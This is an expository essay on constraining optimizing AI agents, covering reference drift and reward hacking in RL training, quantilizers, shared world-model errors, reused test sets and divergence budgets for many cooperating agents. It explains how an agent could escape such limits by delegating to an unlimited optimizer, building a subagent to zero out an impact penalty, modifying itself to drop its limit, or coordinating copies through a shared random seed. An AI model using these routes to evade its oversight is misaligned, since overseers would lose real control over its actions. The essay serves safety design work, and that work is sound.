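*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training language models, describes "reference drift", in which reward rises steadily while divergence from the frozen reference keeps growing and performance on held-out problems falls, typically between steps 100 and 300. The guide recommends a stronger penalty or an earlier stop rather than refreshing the reference, which weakens the anchor to the original model's abilities, unless the training method is designed for refreshes. Refreshing would also reset the measured divergence to zero and hide the warning sign.

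Image generators have a similar problem. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) reports that drift from the pretrained model increases the risk of reward hacking, and adds a penalty for drifting from a fixed reference. But a strong penalty slows learning, and a weak reference can pull the model toward poor images. The fixed reference is therefore the pretrained model with guidance, a technique that makes its images follow the prompt more closely.

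Some developers move the reference because, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains, the penalty for diverging from a fixed reference grows as a model improves, until it prevents further improvement. One remedy, TR-DPO, periodically replaces the reference with a weighted average of itself and the current model.

Suppose the bell-curve policy moves by 2.83 boxes between resets, and each reset gives the current policy a weight of 0.1 in the new reference. The reference falls behind until it trails the policy by about 28 boxes, and then both move at the same speed. The measured divergence levels off at 1 nat, while the divergence from the original policy reaches 100 nats after 100 resets and keeps growing.

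Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) give evidence in *ARMOR* that a fixed original reference can hurt performance. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics, found the checkpoint just before its test results began to fall, and resumed training from there with that checkpoint as the reference. Penalty coefficients from 0.001 to 0.1 only delayed the decline, while a coefficient of 1 prevented it but also stopped improvement. Using the original model as the reference made performance fall rapidly. Their method instead adds a correct answer from the reference model to each group of training samples, and can periodically reset the reference.

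*Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) gradually trained a model to reason in a new language. Late in training, it reset the reference and applied a KL penalty. Performance fell substantially without these two measures, but they were removed together, so the comparison doesn't show how much the reset contributed.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* makes the best case for resets. It argues that reward hacking often occurs at sharp peaks of the learned reward, where a small change in the output greatly changes the score. In its experiments, resets led training to flatter regions where the reward model was more accurate, and results on a summarization task improved. So a policy can move far from the original and still receive fairly accurate scores. But the theory doesn't rule out flat regions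 where the reward is wrong, and better average accuracy doesn't bound rare disasters.

Other developers cap each update directly. In *LoGRA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) predict how far an update would move the model's next-token probabilities, measured as a divergence, and shrink the update if the divergence exceeds a limit. Halving an update cuts its predicted divergence to a quarter, so an update at four times the limit is halved. In their main experiments, the limit fell from 0.0002 to 0.00002 nats per token during training. They also trained a 27-billion-parameter model for more than 1,100 steps with a falling limit. Its score on held-out reasoning problems rose from 39.7% to 62.9%, with no lasting collapse.

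These limits keep training stable but do little to determine how far the model moves in total. Suppose each of 1,100 updates moved the model by 0.00002 nats per token. The model would end about 0.022 nats per token from where it started if the updates had unrelated directions, and about 24 under the quadratic rule if they all shared one direction. Real training probably falls between the two, since the reward gives successive updates a common direction and sampling adds noise. Even the lower figure comes to about 100 nats over a response of 4,700 tokens, roughly the average length at the end of that run.

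A developer can avoid the uncertainty by keeping a copy of the original model and comparing the current model with it directly. Both models give a probability for every token, so the log ratio of a sampled response is easy to compute no matter how many resets came in between. The developer can then reset the training reference while keeping a separate safety budget fixed. Samples will still miss contexts that rarely arise.

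### Delegating to an optimizer

An agent can also delegate its later choices. Suppose the hospital has a purchasing program that searches without limit for the orders with the lowest predicted cost. Pharmacists rarely start it, but the agent can. Starting the program is an action, so it counts toward the agent's divergence. In the formula for a trajectory, the program's orders are part of the environment's responses. These have the same probability whichever policy started the program, so they cancel out of the divergence.

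If the agent is 10 times as likely as the pharmacist to start the program, starting it adds 2.30 nats to the agent's total. The program can then place the rest of the year's orders without adding anything more. If the agent exhausted its budget, it would go back to imitating the pharmacist, but the program would keep ordering.

A trajectory budget still limits the probability of any event, including events that the program causes, to e^b times its probability under the reference policy. But the reference probability of harm now has to include every case in which a pharmacist starts the program and it does harm. A designer who estimates the risk using only the pharmacists' ordinary orders would miss those cases.

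The additive guarantee for separate limits is weakened more. It depends on the assumption that a pharmacist who took over at any point would cause little harm with the next order. Once the program is running, harm may occur no matter what the pharmacist orders.

### How often the reference policy delegates

An older form of this worry concerns satisficers, agents that accept any plan whose score passes a threshold. A satisficer might build a maximizer, because that can be an excellent way to pass the threshold. MIRI replies, in its account of Taylor's work, that maximizing isn't necessarily an effective way to quantilize. If delegating to a maximizer is very unlikely under the reference policy, a quantilizer will rarely do it, however well the maximizer would serve the quantilizer's goal.

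The reply is sound for one choice, but the protection weakens with each new opportunity to delegate. If the reference policy delegates with probability d at each order, a quantilizer may delegate with probability up to d/q. Delegating once is enough to defeat the protection, because the program keeps running. The table uses q = 0.1 and 1,000 orders a year, and assumes that d is the same after every history.

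| Chance that a pharmacist delegates at one order | Pharmacist, within a year | Agent, within a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 0.1% | up to 1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | up to 9.5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.5% | up to 63% |

The share d/q also shows why strong selection is risky. If every plan that delegates scores higher than every plan that doesn't, delegating plans make up a larger share of the top fraction as q falls toward d, and at q = d the agent always delegates. If the trusted people routinely give work to optimizing software, d is large and even mild selection offers little protection.

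Here a trajectory budget alone can be weaker than a per-decision limit. If pharmacists delegate in 0.1% of years, a 7-nat budget allows an agent to delegate every year, because it lets the probability rise by a factor of up to 1,097. Limiting the factor to 10 on each order keeps the chance at 1%. But if delegation takes three separate steps that each look ordinary, the per-step factors can multiply to 1,000. Using both limits protects against a single rare action and against unusual combinations of common ones.

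Another remedy is to count the program's choices as the agent's own. Each order would then add to the total the log ratio between the program's probability of placing it and the pharmacist's. If the program always places orders that a pharmacist would place one time in ten, a 7-nat budget allows three of them, as it does for the agent. This works only if the designer controls the program and knows its probabilities. The designer must also decide what counts as part of the agent. A purchasing program clearly does, but it is less clear whether a spreadsheet formula does, or a colleague who follows the agent's advice.

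### Subagents and impact measures

Researchers found the same gap in impact measures, a different kind of limit that penalizes an agent for large changes to the world. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) proposed a measure that penalizes actions that greatly change how well the agent could achieve a set of auxiliary goals, even if none of those goals matters in itself.

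Stuart Armstrong explains in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* that such an agent can undermine this kind of penalty by building a subagent. The measure counts only what the original agent could achieve itself. Suppose the agent could reach 0.5 on an auxiliary goal if it had done nothing. After it builds a subagent, it can still reach 0.5 alone, but the two together can reach 0.9. The penalty is zero because the agent's own ability hasn't changed. From then on, the agent can do nothing while the subagent pursues the main goal without any penalty.

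The effect of leaving a subagent out of the measure depends on whether the penalty is for losing or gaining ability. An agent and a subagent with the same goal can together achieve at least as much as the agent alone. Ignoring the subagent can therefore only overstate a loss of ability, so a penalty on losses remains a safe upper estimate. A penalty on gains, however, can miss ability gained through the subagent. Armstrong's *Subagents and impact measures* concludes that subagents let an agent become stronger than the penalty would allow, but not weaker. It treats separately the question of whether an agent under each penalty could build such a subagent, since the penalty still applies during construction.

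Divergence accounts have the same gap because they refer to only one agent. However, a quantilizer's guarantee still applies to the act of building the subagent, with a factor the designer knows. An impact penalty gives no such factor unless the designer knows how the penalty compares with the agent's expected gain.

### Would a limited agent keep its limit?

An agent allowed to modify itself could also delegate to a later version of itself that lacks the limit. An ordinary score gives it a reason to do so, because always taking the best option scores at least as well on average as choosing at random. Suppose the reference policy chooses evenly among 100 actions, of which one scores 1.1, nine score 1 and the rest score 0. A 0.1-quantilizer picks at random from the ten best actions and averages 1.01, so it would raise its expected score by 0.09 by becoming a maximizer.

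One proposed solution changes how the agent evaluates its choices. An infrafunction is, roughly, a set of possible utility functions, which the agent uses by judging each probability distribution over actions by its worst expected utility in the set. Suppose the agent believes only that its score differs from the true utility by at most ε on average under the reference policy. The worst case puts the whole error on the action whose likelihood ratio is highest, so the value of a policy is

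$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U]-\varepsilon\,\max_a\frac{\pi(a)}{\rho(a)}$$

This has the same form as Kosoy's objective for states, and a quantilizer maximizes it. In the example, let ε be 0.01. Always taking the best action has a ratio of 100 and a value of 1.1 − 1 = 0.1. Choosing evenly among the top ten has a ratio of 10 and a value of 1.01 − 0.1 = 0.91. The agent now scores lower on its own objective if it removes the randomness.

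Other assumptions about the error lead to different behaviour. If the agent knows a bound on the root-mean-square error, the penalty becomes ε√(1+χ²), and the best policy favours each action in proportion to how far its score exceeds a threshold. If it knows a bound on the error of every single action, it maximizes over the actions the reference policy might take. So the agent wants to keep its limit on optimization only as long as it believes rare actions may have large errors.

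A theorem extends this to sequences of decisions. If the agent updates its infrafunction in the right way after each history, following the updated version does at least as well, by the original standard, as switching to any other goal. But the update depends on what the agent would have done after other histories. If its policy already does well on one possible utility function after those histories, the agent can give that function less attention after this one. The theorem therefore applies to a policy for the whole trajectory. It gives an agent that quantilizes each order separately no reason to keep the limit on later orders.

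Critics point out that most of the difficulty is in the assumption about ε. If building an unlimited optimizer would be disastrous and the average error under the reference policy is small, then that policy must almost never build one, and an ordinary quantilizer that selects a complete policy would rarely build one either. If the reference policy builds such optimizers fairly often, the assumption is false and the theorem's guarantee applies to a mistaken objective. For instance, if people are equally likely to build a limited successor and an unlimited one, a quantilizer that ranks the two by predicted score will tend to choose the unlimited one.

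## Independent and shared errors in the model

A world model with a small average error can do little damage or a lot, depending on whether the same error recurs in later decisions. Errors are independent if the error in one decision is unrelated to the errors in others, as when the hospital agent's demand forecast is too high on Monday and too low on Tuesday by chance. A shared error, such as the agent's mistake about refrigerated drugs, recurs because many decisions use the same world model.

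### One flaw and 1,000 decisions

Suppose one candidate plan in 100,000 exploits a flaw in the world model, and such a plan always gets the highest score. The agent examines 100 new candidates for each of 1,000 decisions. If errors are independent, each decision has about a 0.1% chance of going wrong, so about one of the 1,000 will go wrong on average.

Now suppose the flaw stays the same throughout, and the agent remembers its best plan and considers it again each time. Decision t then goes wrong if any of the first 100t candidates exploits the flaw. The expected number of bad decisions is

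$$\sum_{t=1}^{1000}\Big[1-\big(1-10^{-5}\big)^{100t}\Big]\approx 368$$

The agent has a 63% chance of finding the flaw at all. If it does, it makes about 580 bad decisions on average. The high total depends on the agent's memory:

| Errors | Candidates at each decision | Average number of bad decisions | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 100 new ones | 1 | 63% |
| Shared | The same 100 every time | 1 | 0.1% |
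| Shared | 100 new ones, nothing remembered | 1 | 63% |
| Shared | 100 new ones and the best plan so far | 368 | 63% |

The effective search size is the number of candidates the agent has compared under the same errors. For the agent with a memory, it reaches 100,000 by the last decision, although the agent never examines more than 101 candidates in a single decision. If the errors are normally distributed and the candidates are equally good, the one that looks best out of 100 looks about 2.5 standard deviations better than it is, and the one that looks best out of 100,000 about 4.4.

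The larger search is much more harmful when extreme errors are common. Under El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rule of thumb for power-law errors, safely choosing the top 1 in 100,000 would require a correlation of 0.99999999995 between score and true value. When errors and true values are both normally distributed, a correlation of 0.99 keeps the score useful down to roughly the top 1 in 50 billion.

Counting candidates is therefore a poor substitute for measuring divergence from a fixed reference policy. If the agent draws 100 fresh candidates from that policy and keeps the best, it picks an exploiting plan at most 0.1% of the time, whether or not the flaw is shared. An agent that has found such a plan and remembers it picks it every time. The plan's likelihood ratio is then 100,000, compared with a maximum of 100 for best-of-100 sampling. A designer can catch the first repetition by tracking this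 ratio, but not by only counting new candidates. If the designer keeps retraining the reference policy on the agent's best-scoring plans, however, this warning is lost.

### Errors that don't cancel

Shared errors also make bad years worse for an agent with no memory. Let each decision's error have standard deviation σ, and let any two errors have correlation r. The variance of their sum is

$$\mathrm{Var}\Big(\sum_{t=1}^{T}e_t\Big)=T\sigma^2\,\big[1+(T-1)\,r\big]$$

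With 1,000 decisions and a correlation of r = 0.1, the term in brackets is 100.9, so the average of the 1,000 errors is as uncertain as the average of about 10 independent ones. Adding more decisions barely reduces that uncertainty, because the equivalent number of independent errors never exceeds 1/r, which is 10 here.

Suppose each order wastes $50 on average, with a standard deviation of $50. The expected waste over a year of 1,000 orders is $50,000 whatever the correlation between errors, and the additive guarantee limits only this expected value. In a year two standard deviations worse than average, the waste is about $53,000 if the errors are independent, but about $82,000 if their correlation is 0.1.

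### What choices reveal about errors

Counting candidates works for an agent that only remembers and compares, but not for one that learns from its results in more complicated ways. Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, measure the search by information instead. An analyst has estimates φ₁, …, φ_m with true values μ₁, …, μ_m, and chooses one of them, T, after seeing the data. If large errors are no more common than under a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, then

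$$\big|\mathbb{E}[\phi_T-\mu_T]\big|\;\le\;\sigma\sqrt{2\,I(T;\phi)}$$

The left side is the selection bias, the average error of the chosen estimate. On the right, I(T; φ) is the mutual information, which measures in nats how much the choice reveals about the estimates. If the analyst chooses without looking at the estimates, both the mutual information and the bias are zero.

The proof bounds how far an option's average error can be from zero among the cases in which the analyst chose that option. For option i, call this difference Δ. A difference of Δ requires a KL divergence of at least Δ²/(2σ²), the same expression as for the bell-curve policy whose average order size moved. The mutual information I is at least the average of these divergences, so the average of Δ² is at most 2σ²I and the average of Δ is at most σ√(2I).

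If m options are equally good and the analyst takes the highest estimate, the information is log m nats and the bound becomes σ√(2 log m). An analyst who instead picks at random from the m₀ highest estimates, as a quantilizer does, uses only log(m/m₀) nats. With q = m₀/m = 0.1, this is 2.30 nats, so the estimate of the chosen option is at most 2.15σ too high on average (about 1.75σ for normal errors).

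Some uses of the data cause no bias. Russo and Zou consider a biologist who looks for markers with a non-zero average and first discards those that vary little between samples. In normally distributed data, a marker's sample variance is independent of its sample average, so this step does not bias the averages, however many markers the biologist discards.

When the analyst chooses each question after seeing earlier answers, the information adds up. Write Y_i for the answer at step i and H_k for the history after k steps. Then

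$$I(T_{k+1};\phi)\;\le\;\sum_{i=1}^{k} I\big(Y_i;\phi_{T_i}\mid H_{i-1},T_i\big)$$

This allows far more bias than memory alone can produce. If each decision reveals only which of 100 candidates scored highest, it provides at most 4.6 nats. A thousand such decisions could provide 4,605 nats, enough in principle for a bias of 96σ. An agent that only keeps its best plan across those decisions has picked one of 100,000 candidates, which takes at most 11.5 nats and limits the bias to 4.8σ.

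Combining results can raise a score much more than picking the best one. Suppose a test has 10,000 true-or-false questions whose answers were set by coin flips, so skill can't raise anyone's expected score above 50%. Among 1,000 randomly completed answer sheets, the best scores about 51.6% on average. Someone who knows all the scores can reverse every answer on the sheets that scored below half, then take a majority vote on each question to produce a sheet that scores about 60%. A planner could do something similar by learning which features slightly raise a plan's score and combining them in one plan.

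Adding noise to the answers slows the growth of the error. Russo and Zou show that with exact answers the error can grow with the square root of the number of steps, while suitable noise limits the growth to the fourth root. Ignoring constants, over 10,000 steps the error then grows by a factor of 10 instead of 100.

This bound limits only the bias from errors in the world model that would change if someone collected the data again. If the hospital's records never show which refrigerated drugs spoiled, a model trained on next year's records will probably have the same flaw, and a plan can exploit it even without unlucky sampling.

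### Reused test sets

When machine-learning researchers evaluate many models on the same test set, a fixed collection of examples with known answers, the models share errors because the set's accidental peculiarities affect every score. If the researchers choose k models in advance and the test set has n examples, the measurement error grows roughly as √(log k / n). If they choose each model after seeing earlier scores, the error can grow as √(k/n), which *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes as exponentially worse in k.

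Early evidence suggested that reusing a test set could lead to overfitting. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) pointed to Kaggle's data-science competitions, where comparing scores on a reused test set with scores on fresh data often revealed significant overfitting. Recht and colleagues later made new test sets for two image-recognition benchmarks, ImageNet and CIFAR-10, which had been reused for almost a decade. Accuracy generally fell on the new images, but the models that did better on the old ones still did better, and there was little or no sign of adaptive overfitting. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) cites a study of Kaggle's classification competitions that also found no significant adaptive overfitting.

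One reason may be that researchers keep trying similar models. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 ImageNet models. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with 62% if their mistakes had been independent. A near copy of an earlier model adds little to the search. A guarantee that accounts for this covers about four times as many models as the standard one.

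Automated searches can also avoid overfitting. Overtuning occurs when further search improves the measured score but leaves a worse model. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) found none in about 60% of the searches over training settings that it examined. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) had AI agents develop models for eight tasks. A fresh agent could largely reproduce the results from a 32-token description, without access to the validation data that the first agent had used to compare models. This suggests that the successful strategies were simple and contained little information about chance patterns in those data.

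The same agents overfitted when the researchers gave them the validation data and told them to maximize the validation score by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, that score was more than 10% better than the score on unseen data. Results from ordinary research are therefore weak evidence about a planner that optimizes only its score.

Publishing only the best of many results also causes bias, even if nobody adapts to the earlier ones. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models by users' votes. They found that Meta had tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4. They also submitted two identical copies of one of their own models, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about 20 points, so chance easily explains the gap. With errors of that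 size, the best of 27 identical models would score about 20 points too high on average.

The paper's estimate of the gain from testing different versions is less reliable. It gives about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another. Several of the researchers also work for Cohere, which competes on the site.

Private versions of one model tend to resemble each other, so Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculate that 27 of them need the same statistical correction as only 5 to 19 independent tries, depending on how similar the versions are. They also checked 394 claims that a model on another leaderboard was better than a neighbour in the ranking, and 391 lacked statistical support even before any correction for private testing.

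The resulting errors are often small. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the leading score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, was 0.9 percentage points too high. An error of that size still matters for rankings, since 7 of the 13 increases in the top score during 2025 were smaller than that. But a test score has low random error because it averages over many examples, whereas a world model's prediction for one unusual plan is not averaged in this way, so its error can be larger.

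### Different models, same mistakes

Having a second world model check the first helps only if the two make different mistakes, and language models often make the same ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a second set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

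Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when from different companies. Some of this agreement may come from faulty answer keys, which would mark good models wrong for giving the same correct answer. Kim and colleagues also found that a model used as a judge overrates models less accurate than itself, because it marks a mistake as correct if it makes the same one.

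*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a similar pattern in forecasts from GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, while the paper gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. By the variance formula, averaging three such models is equivalent to averaging about 1.2 independent models. Averaging three people whose errors had a correlation of 0.2 would be equivalent to averaging about 2.1 independent people.

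A majority vote can be less accurate than the best single model. On questions about Colombian law, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that answered incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but voting does not identify which one. The weaker models in the vote may partly explain its lower accuracy.

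Software engineers encountered shared errors long before language models. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported an experiment in which students at two universities independently wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification. In a million tests, multiple versions failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. The students had evidently found the same parts of the problem difficult.

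### How much a second model can help

Suppose the earlier agent that remembers its best plan may use a plan only if a second world model also rates it highly. The benefit of this check depends on how often the second model also overrates plans that exploit errors in the first.

| Share of exploiting plans that fool both models | Chance of finding one in 1,000 decisions | Average number of bad decisions |
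|---|---|---|
| 100% | 63% | 368 |
| 60% | 45% | 248 |
| 10% | 9.5% | 48 |
| 0.001% (independent errors) | 0.001% | 0.005 |

We can't infer what this share would be for plans from agreement on multiple-choice questions. In the table, the second model prevents only about a third of the bad decisions with a 60% overlap and about 87% with a 10% overlap, though even then 48 remain on average. Rejecting every plan on which the models disagree still leaves the plans that both get wrong, and a longer search finds more of them.

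Using different data is probably more effective than using a different developer or architecture. If both models learn from the same purchase records, both may fail to learn when refrigerated drugs spoil. A simple table of storage test results could catch the resulting errors, even if it were useless for any other planning.

### Correcting or retiring the model

Correcting the model after each discovered error can greatly reduce repeated errors. If the hospital notices the first bad decision immediately and fixes the flaw, the expected number of bad decisions falls from 368 to 0.63. If the damage takes 50 decisions to appear, the expected number is about 31. The hospital must also remove the bad plan from the agent's memory, or retrain any policy that learned from it, unless the corrected model reliably gives the plan a low score.

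A world model may have many such flaws. If it had 100 separate ones, each as rare as the flaw in the example, the agent would find about 63 during the year, and about 37 would remain after the hospital corrected those. Some kinds of harm may be harder to notice than others. Spoiled stock shows up in an inventory, but a slightly less effective drug may go unnoticed, so repeated correction can leave mainly the errors that nobody detects. Correction also comes too late if the first mistake is catastrophic.

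Retiring a model after a set amount of use doesn't depend on noticing an error. Russo and Zou describe a preset information budget at which an analyst must stop using a dataset. Bertran and colleagues apply a similar limit to their validation data. In one experiment, an agent could submit at most 50 models and learned only whether each beat the previous best, and the process stopped after seven improvements. With 5,000 validation examples, they could guarantee with 95% confidence that measured accuracy was within 2.4 percentage points of true accuracy at the first improvement and within 4.7 at the seventh. Performance was at least as good as when the agent saw full numerical scores.

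The designer of a planner could replace the world model and clear the agent's memory every 100 decisions. In the example, this would reduce the expected number of bad decisions from 368 to about 49. It would work even if every new model had the same flaw, because the agent would have to find the flaw again each time. However, the agent would also lose the good plans it had found. If the new models' flaws were independent of the old ones, the agent could keep its plans and rescore them, since a plan that exploited the old model would usually get an ordinary score from the new one. Under either policy, the chance of at least one bad decision in the year would still be about 63%.

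## One budget for many deployments and cooperating agents

Suppose 20 hospitals each run a copy of the ordering agent. On any morning, each agent has a 50% chance of placing an emergency order, the same chance as its hospital's pharmacist. If the agents choose independently, all 20 place an order on about one morning in a million. If they all follow the same coin flip, all 20 order on half of all mornings, even though each agent still orders exactly as often as its pharmacist would.

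Even a limit that allowed no divergence in how often any single agent orders would permit this change. To prevent it, a designer has to limit the group's divergence.

### The cost of coordination

Write P for the joint distribution of the n agents' actions, P_i for agent i's own distribution when we ignore the others, and ρ_i for its reference policy. Suppose the pharmacists would act independently of each other. The group's likelihood ratio then splits into two factors:

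$$\frac{P(a_1,\dots,a_n)}{\prod_i\rho_i(a_i)}=\frac{P(a_1,\dots,a_n)}{\prod_i P_i(a_i)}\;\prod_i\frac{P_i(a_i)}{\rho_i(a_i)}$$

Taking logarithms and averaging over the agents' actual behaviour gives

$$\mathrm{KL}\Big(P\,\Big\|\,\prod_i\rho_i\Big)=\sum_i\mathrm{KL}(P_i\|\rho_i)+\mathrm{KL}\Big(P\,\Big\|\,\prod_i P_i\Big)$$

The last term is the total correlation. It measures how far the agents' joint behaviour is from what it would be if each ordered as often as before but independently of the others. It is never negative, so the sum of the individual divergences never exceeds the group's divergence.

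In the example, each agent's individual divergence is zero. When the agents follow one coin, only two outcomes are possible, each with a probability of one half instead of 1 in 1,048,576. The likelihood ratio of each is 524,288, so the total correlation is 13.2 nats. A KL budget of 7 nats for the group would still let all 20 agents order on half of all mornings, because raising the probability of that event to 50% takes only 6.2 nats. A 7-nat limit on the group's maximum divergence would cap that probability at about 1 in 956.

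Partial coordination also matters. If each agent follows the shared coin half the time and otherwise flips its own, the correlation between any two agents is only 0.25, but all 20 place an order about once in 631 mornings. If each follows the shared coin a tenth of the time, the correlation is 0.01 and all 20 order about once in 306,000 mornings.

Coordination, like shared errors, leaves the expected total of additive harms unchanged but widens its spread. With the shared coin, the standard deviation of the number of orders per morning rises from 2.2 to 10.

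### Shared signals and shared random numbers

Whether separate accounts for each agent reveal the coordination depends on the coin's source. Suppose the coin is a public signal, such as whether the last digit of the wholesaler's price is even, and every agent orders exactly when that digit is even. The pharmacists ignore the digit. Averaged over all prices, each agent orders as often as its pharmacist. But at any particular price, the agent always makes a choice that the pharmacist would make only half the time, a divergence of 0.69 nats.

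The 20 accounts then add up to 13.9 nats, slightly more than the total correlation, because they also include the dependence between the orders and the price. So accounts that compare the two policies at every history, as a running budget does, record this coordination even though each covers only one agent.

Suppose the agents are identical copies that generate their random numbers from the same seed. At every history, each copy gives an order a probability of one half, as the pharmacist would, so every account stays at zero. But all the copies draw the same number and make the same choice. Limits on each agent's probabilities can't prevent this. The operator has to give every copy its own random draws, from a source the agents can't influence.

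An operator can also look for coordination in the daily totals. The number of orders per day has a variance of 5 if the agents are independent and 100 if they all follow one coin. A correlation of 0.01 between agents raises the variance only to 5.95, and the operator would need a few hundred mornings to distinguish that from chance. If the agents followed the shared coin on one morning in 10,000 and were otherwise independent, the chance that all 20 order would be about 53 times as high as under full independence, but the group's KL divergence would be only about 0.0003 nats and the daily totals would probably look normal for years.

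The people the agents replace may also coordinate, and this may prevent harm. Suppose two hospitals share one emergency dose of antivenom. Each pharmacist uses it in half of all weeks, and they telephone each other so that they never both use it in the same week. Two agents that match these frequencies but choose independently will both try to use the dose in a quarter of all weeks. Each agent matches its own pharmacist exactly, but the pair's divergence from the pharmacists is infinite, because the pharmacists never both use the dose in the same week. A designer who builds the reference policies from each hospital's separate records would miss this, so the reference for a group of agents should be the joint behaviour of the people it replaces.

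### When budgets need not be added

When analyses use disjoint data, their combined privacy loss is at most the largest of their individual limits instead of the total, a rule called parallel composition. Suppose a hospital publishes a noisy count of diabetic patients for each of its 50 wards, with a limit of 0.1 nats per count. If every patient stays in one ward, removing a patient's record affects only that ward's count. The other 49 counts have the same distribution with or without the record, so they cancel out of the likelihood ratio. The patient's privacy loss is therefore at most 0.1 nats, not the total of 5. The rule doesn't apply to a patient who has stayed in three wards, whose loss could reach 0.3 nats.

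Limited optimizers have a similar rule, though for a different reason. Two neighbouring datasets differ in one record, whereas an operator who deploys 1,000 agents replaces 1,000 pharmacists at once. The group's likelihood ratios therefore still multiply, but the factor for the expected harm need not grow. Let c_i be the harm at hospital i, and suppose it depends only on what happens there. If agent i has a budget of b_i nats of maximum divergence, then

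$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_i c_i\Big]\;\le\;\sum_i e^{b_i}\,\mathbb{E}_\rho[c_i]\;\le\;e^{\max_i b_i}\;\mathbb{E}_\rho\Big[\sum_i c_i\Big]$$

If each of 1,000 hospitals has a budget of 7 nats, the group could diverge from the pharmacists by up to 7,000 nats, but its expected harm is at most 1,097 times theirs. If each pharmacist has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a disaster in a year, the chance of at least one disaster among the 1,000 agents is at most about 1 in 912. The bound holds even if the agents coordinate or share errors, though disasters may then cluster in the same year.

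The rule requires each hospital's surroundings to respond the same way whether the other hospitals use agents or pharmacists. A shared wholesaler breaks this condition. Suppose each pharmacist has a 10% chance of placing a large order on a given morning, and 200 large orders empty the warehouse. A thousand pharmacists would place 100 large orders on average and reach 200 less than once in 10^19 mornings. A thousand agents with q = 0.5 that rank large orders highest would each place one 20% of the time, so they would average 200 and empty the warehouse on about half of all mornings.

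Suppose one hospital has kept its pharmacist. Her behaviour hasn't changed, but her chance of finding the warehouse empty has risen from almost zero to about one half. For her hospital, the other 999 hospitals are part of the environment, and their responses no longer cancel out of the likelihood ratio.

Other connections can have the same effect. If the agents' orders push up the market price, hospitals that use a different wholesaler also pay more. On a shared computer network, a message from one agent can change what hundreds of others do. Treating every hospital's orders as actions in one joint account makes the environment's responses cancel again, but requires adding up all the agents' budgets.

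The designer only needs to add up budgets across hospitals that can affect each other. Suppose the 1,000 hospitals buy from 50 wholesalers, with 20 hospitals each, and shortages stay local. A limit of 7 nats for each wholesaler's customers then allows 0.35 nats per agent, compared with 0.007 if all 1,000 hospitals used one wholesaler. But if the 50 wholesalers all buy from one manufacturer, all 1,000 hospitals count as one group for any shortage that begins with the manufacturer.

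### Agents that act at the same time

A central account has to cover agents whose actions overlap. Privacy researchers call the corresponding problem concurrent composition. It concerns interactive mechanisms, which are programs that keep a dataset and some internal state and answer a series of questions. An analyst might question one mechanism, use its answer to choose a question for another, and then return to the first. Composition theorems for mechanisms that run one after another don't cover this case.

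*Concurrent Composition of Differential Privacy* first studied this problem and proved that interleaving the questions adds no privacy loss if each mechanism's limit has no failure probability. For limits with a failure probability, its bound was worse than the one obtained by simply adding the limits. Lyu (2022), in *Composition Theorems for Interactive Differential Privacy*, proved that interleaving adds no privacy loss in that case either, and that limits on Rényi divergence add up for any fixed order above 1.

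The proof reduces a long conversation to one random bit. Call the two neighbouring datasets 0 and 1, and suppose a mechanism's whole conversation has a limit of ε. Someone who receives one noisy report of which dataset the mechanism holds, correct with probability e^ε/(1+e^ε), can simulate the conversation exactly. For ε = 0.1, the report is correct 52.5% of the time. An analyst who queries ten such mechanisms, in any order, therefore learns no more than someone who received ten noisy bits at the start.

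Lyu applies the result to a data centre where several analysts collude. If 100 analysts with a quota of 0.01 nats each coordinate their questions, their total is still at most 1 nat, or about 0.54 nats with a failure probability of one in a million. The same limits apply to one analyst who uses the quotas in turn. *Adaptive Privacy Composition for Accuracy-first Mechanisms* (2023) uses this kind of result to account for each interactive system separately and still give a guarantee for all of them together.

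For limited optimizers, the corresponding rule for maximum divergence follows from multiplying likelihood ratios. Each agent's actions, taken together with the others' in the order they happen, contribute one ratio each, between the action's probabilities under the two policies given what that agent has seen. If agent i stays within b_i nats on every possible history, the group stays within the sum of the budgets, however the agents' actions overlap.

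This remains true if the agents exchange messages, as long as the messages are part of the recorded history. Lyu assumes that the mechanisms do not communicate directly, but an analyst may pass information from one to another through the questions they ask. The theorem excludes hidden connections between the mechanisms, such as a shared random seed.

Messages between agents make it harder to choose a reference policy. No pharmacist has received a message from another hospital's ordering agent, so records of pharmacists don't show how one would respond. A learned imitator may treat the first such message as a novel event, like the red light in the coin example, and give some probability to a harmful reply.

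### Ways to divide a budget

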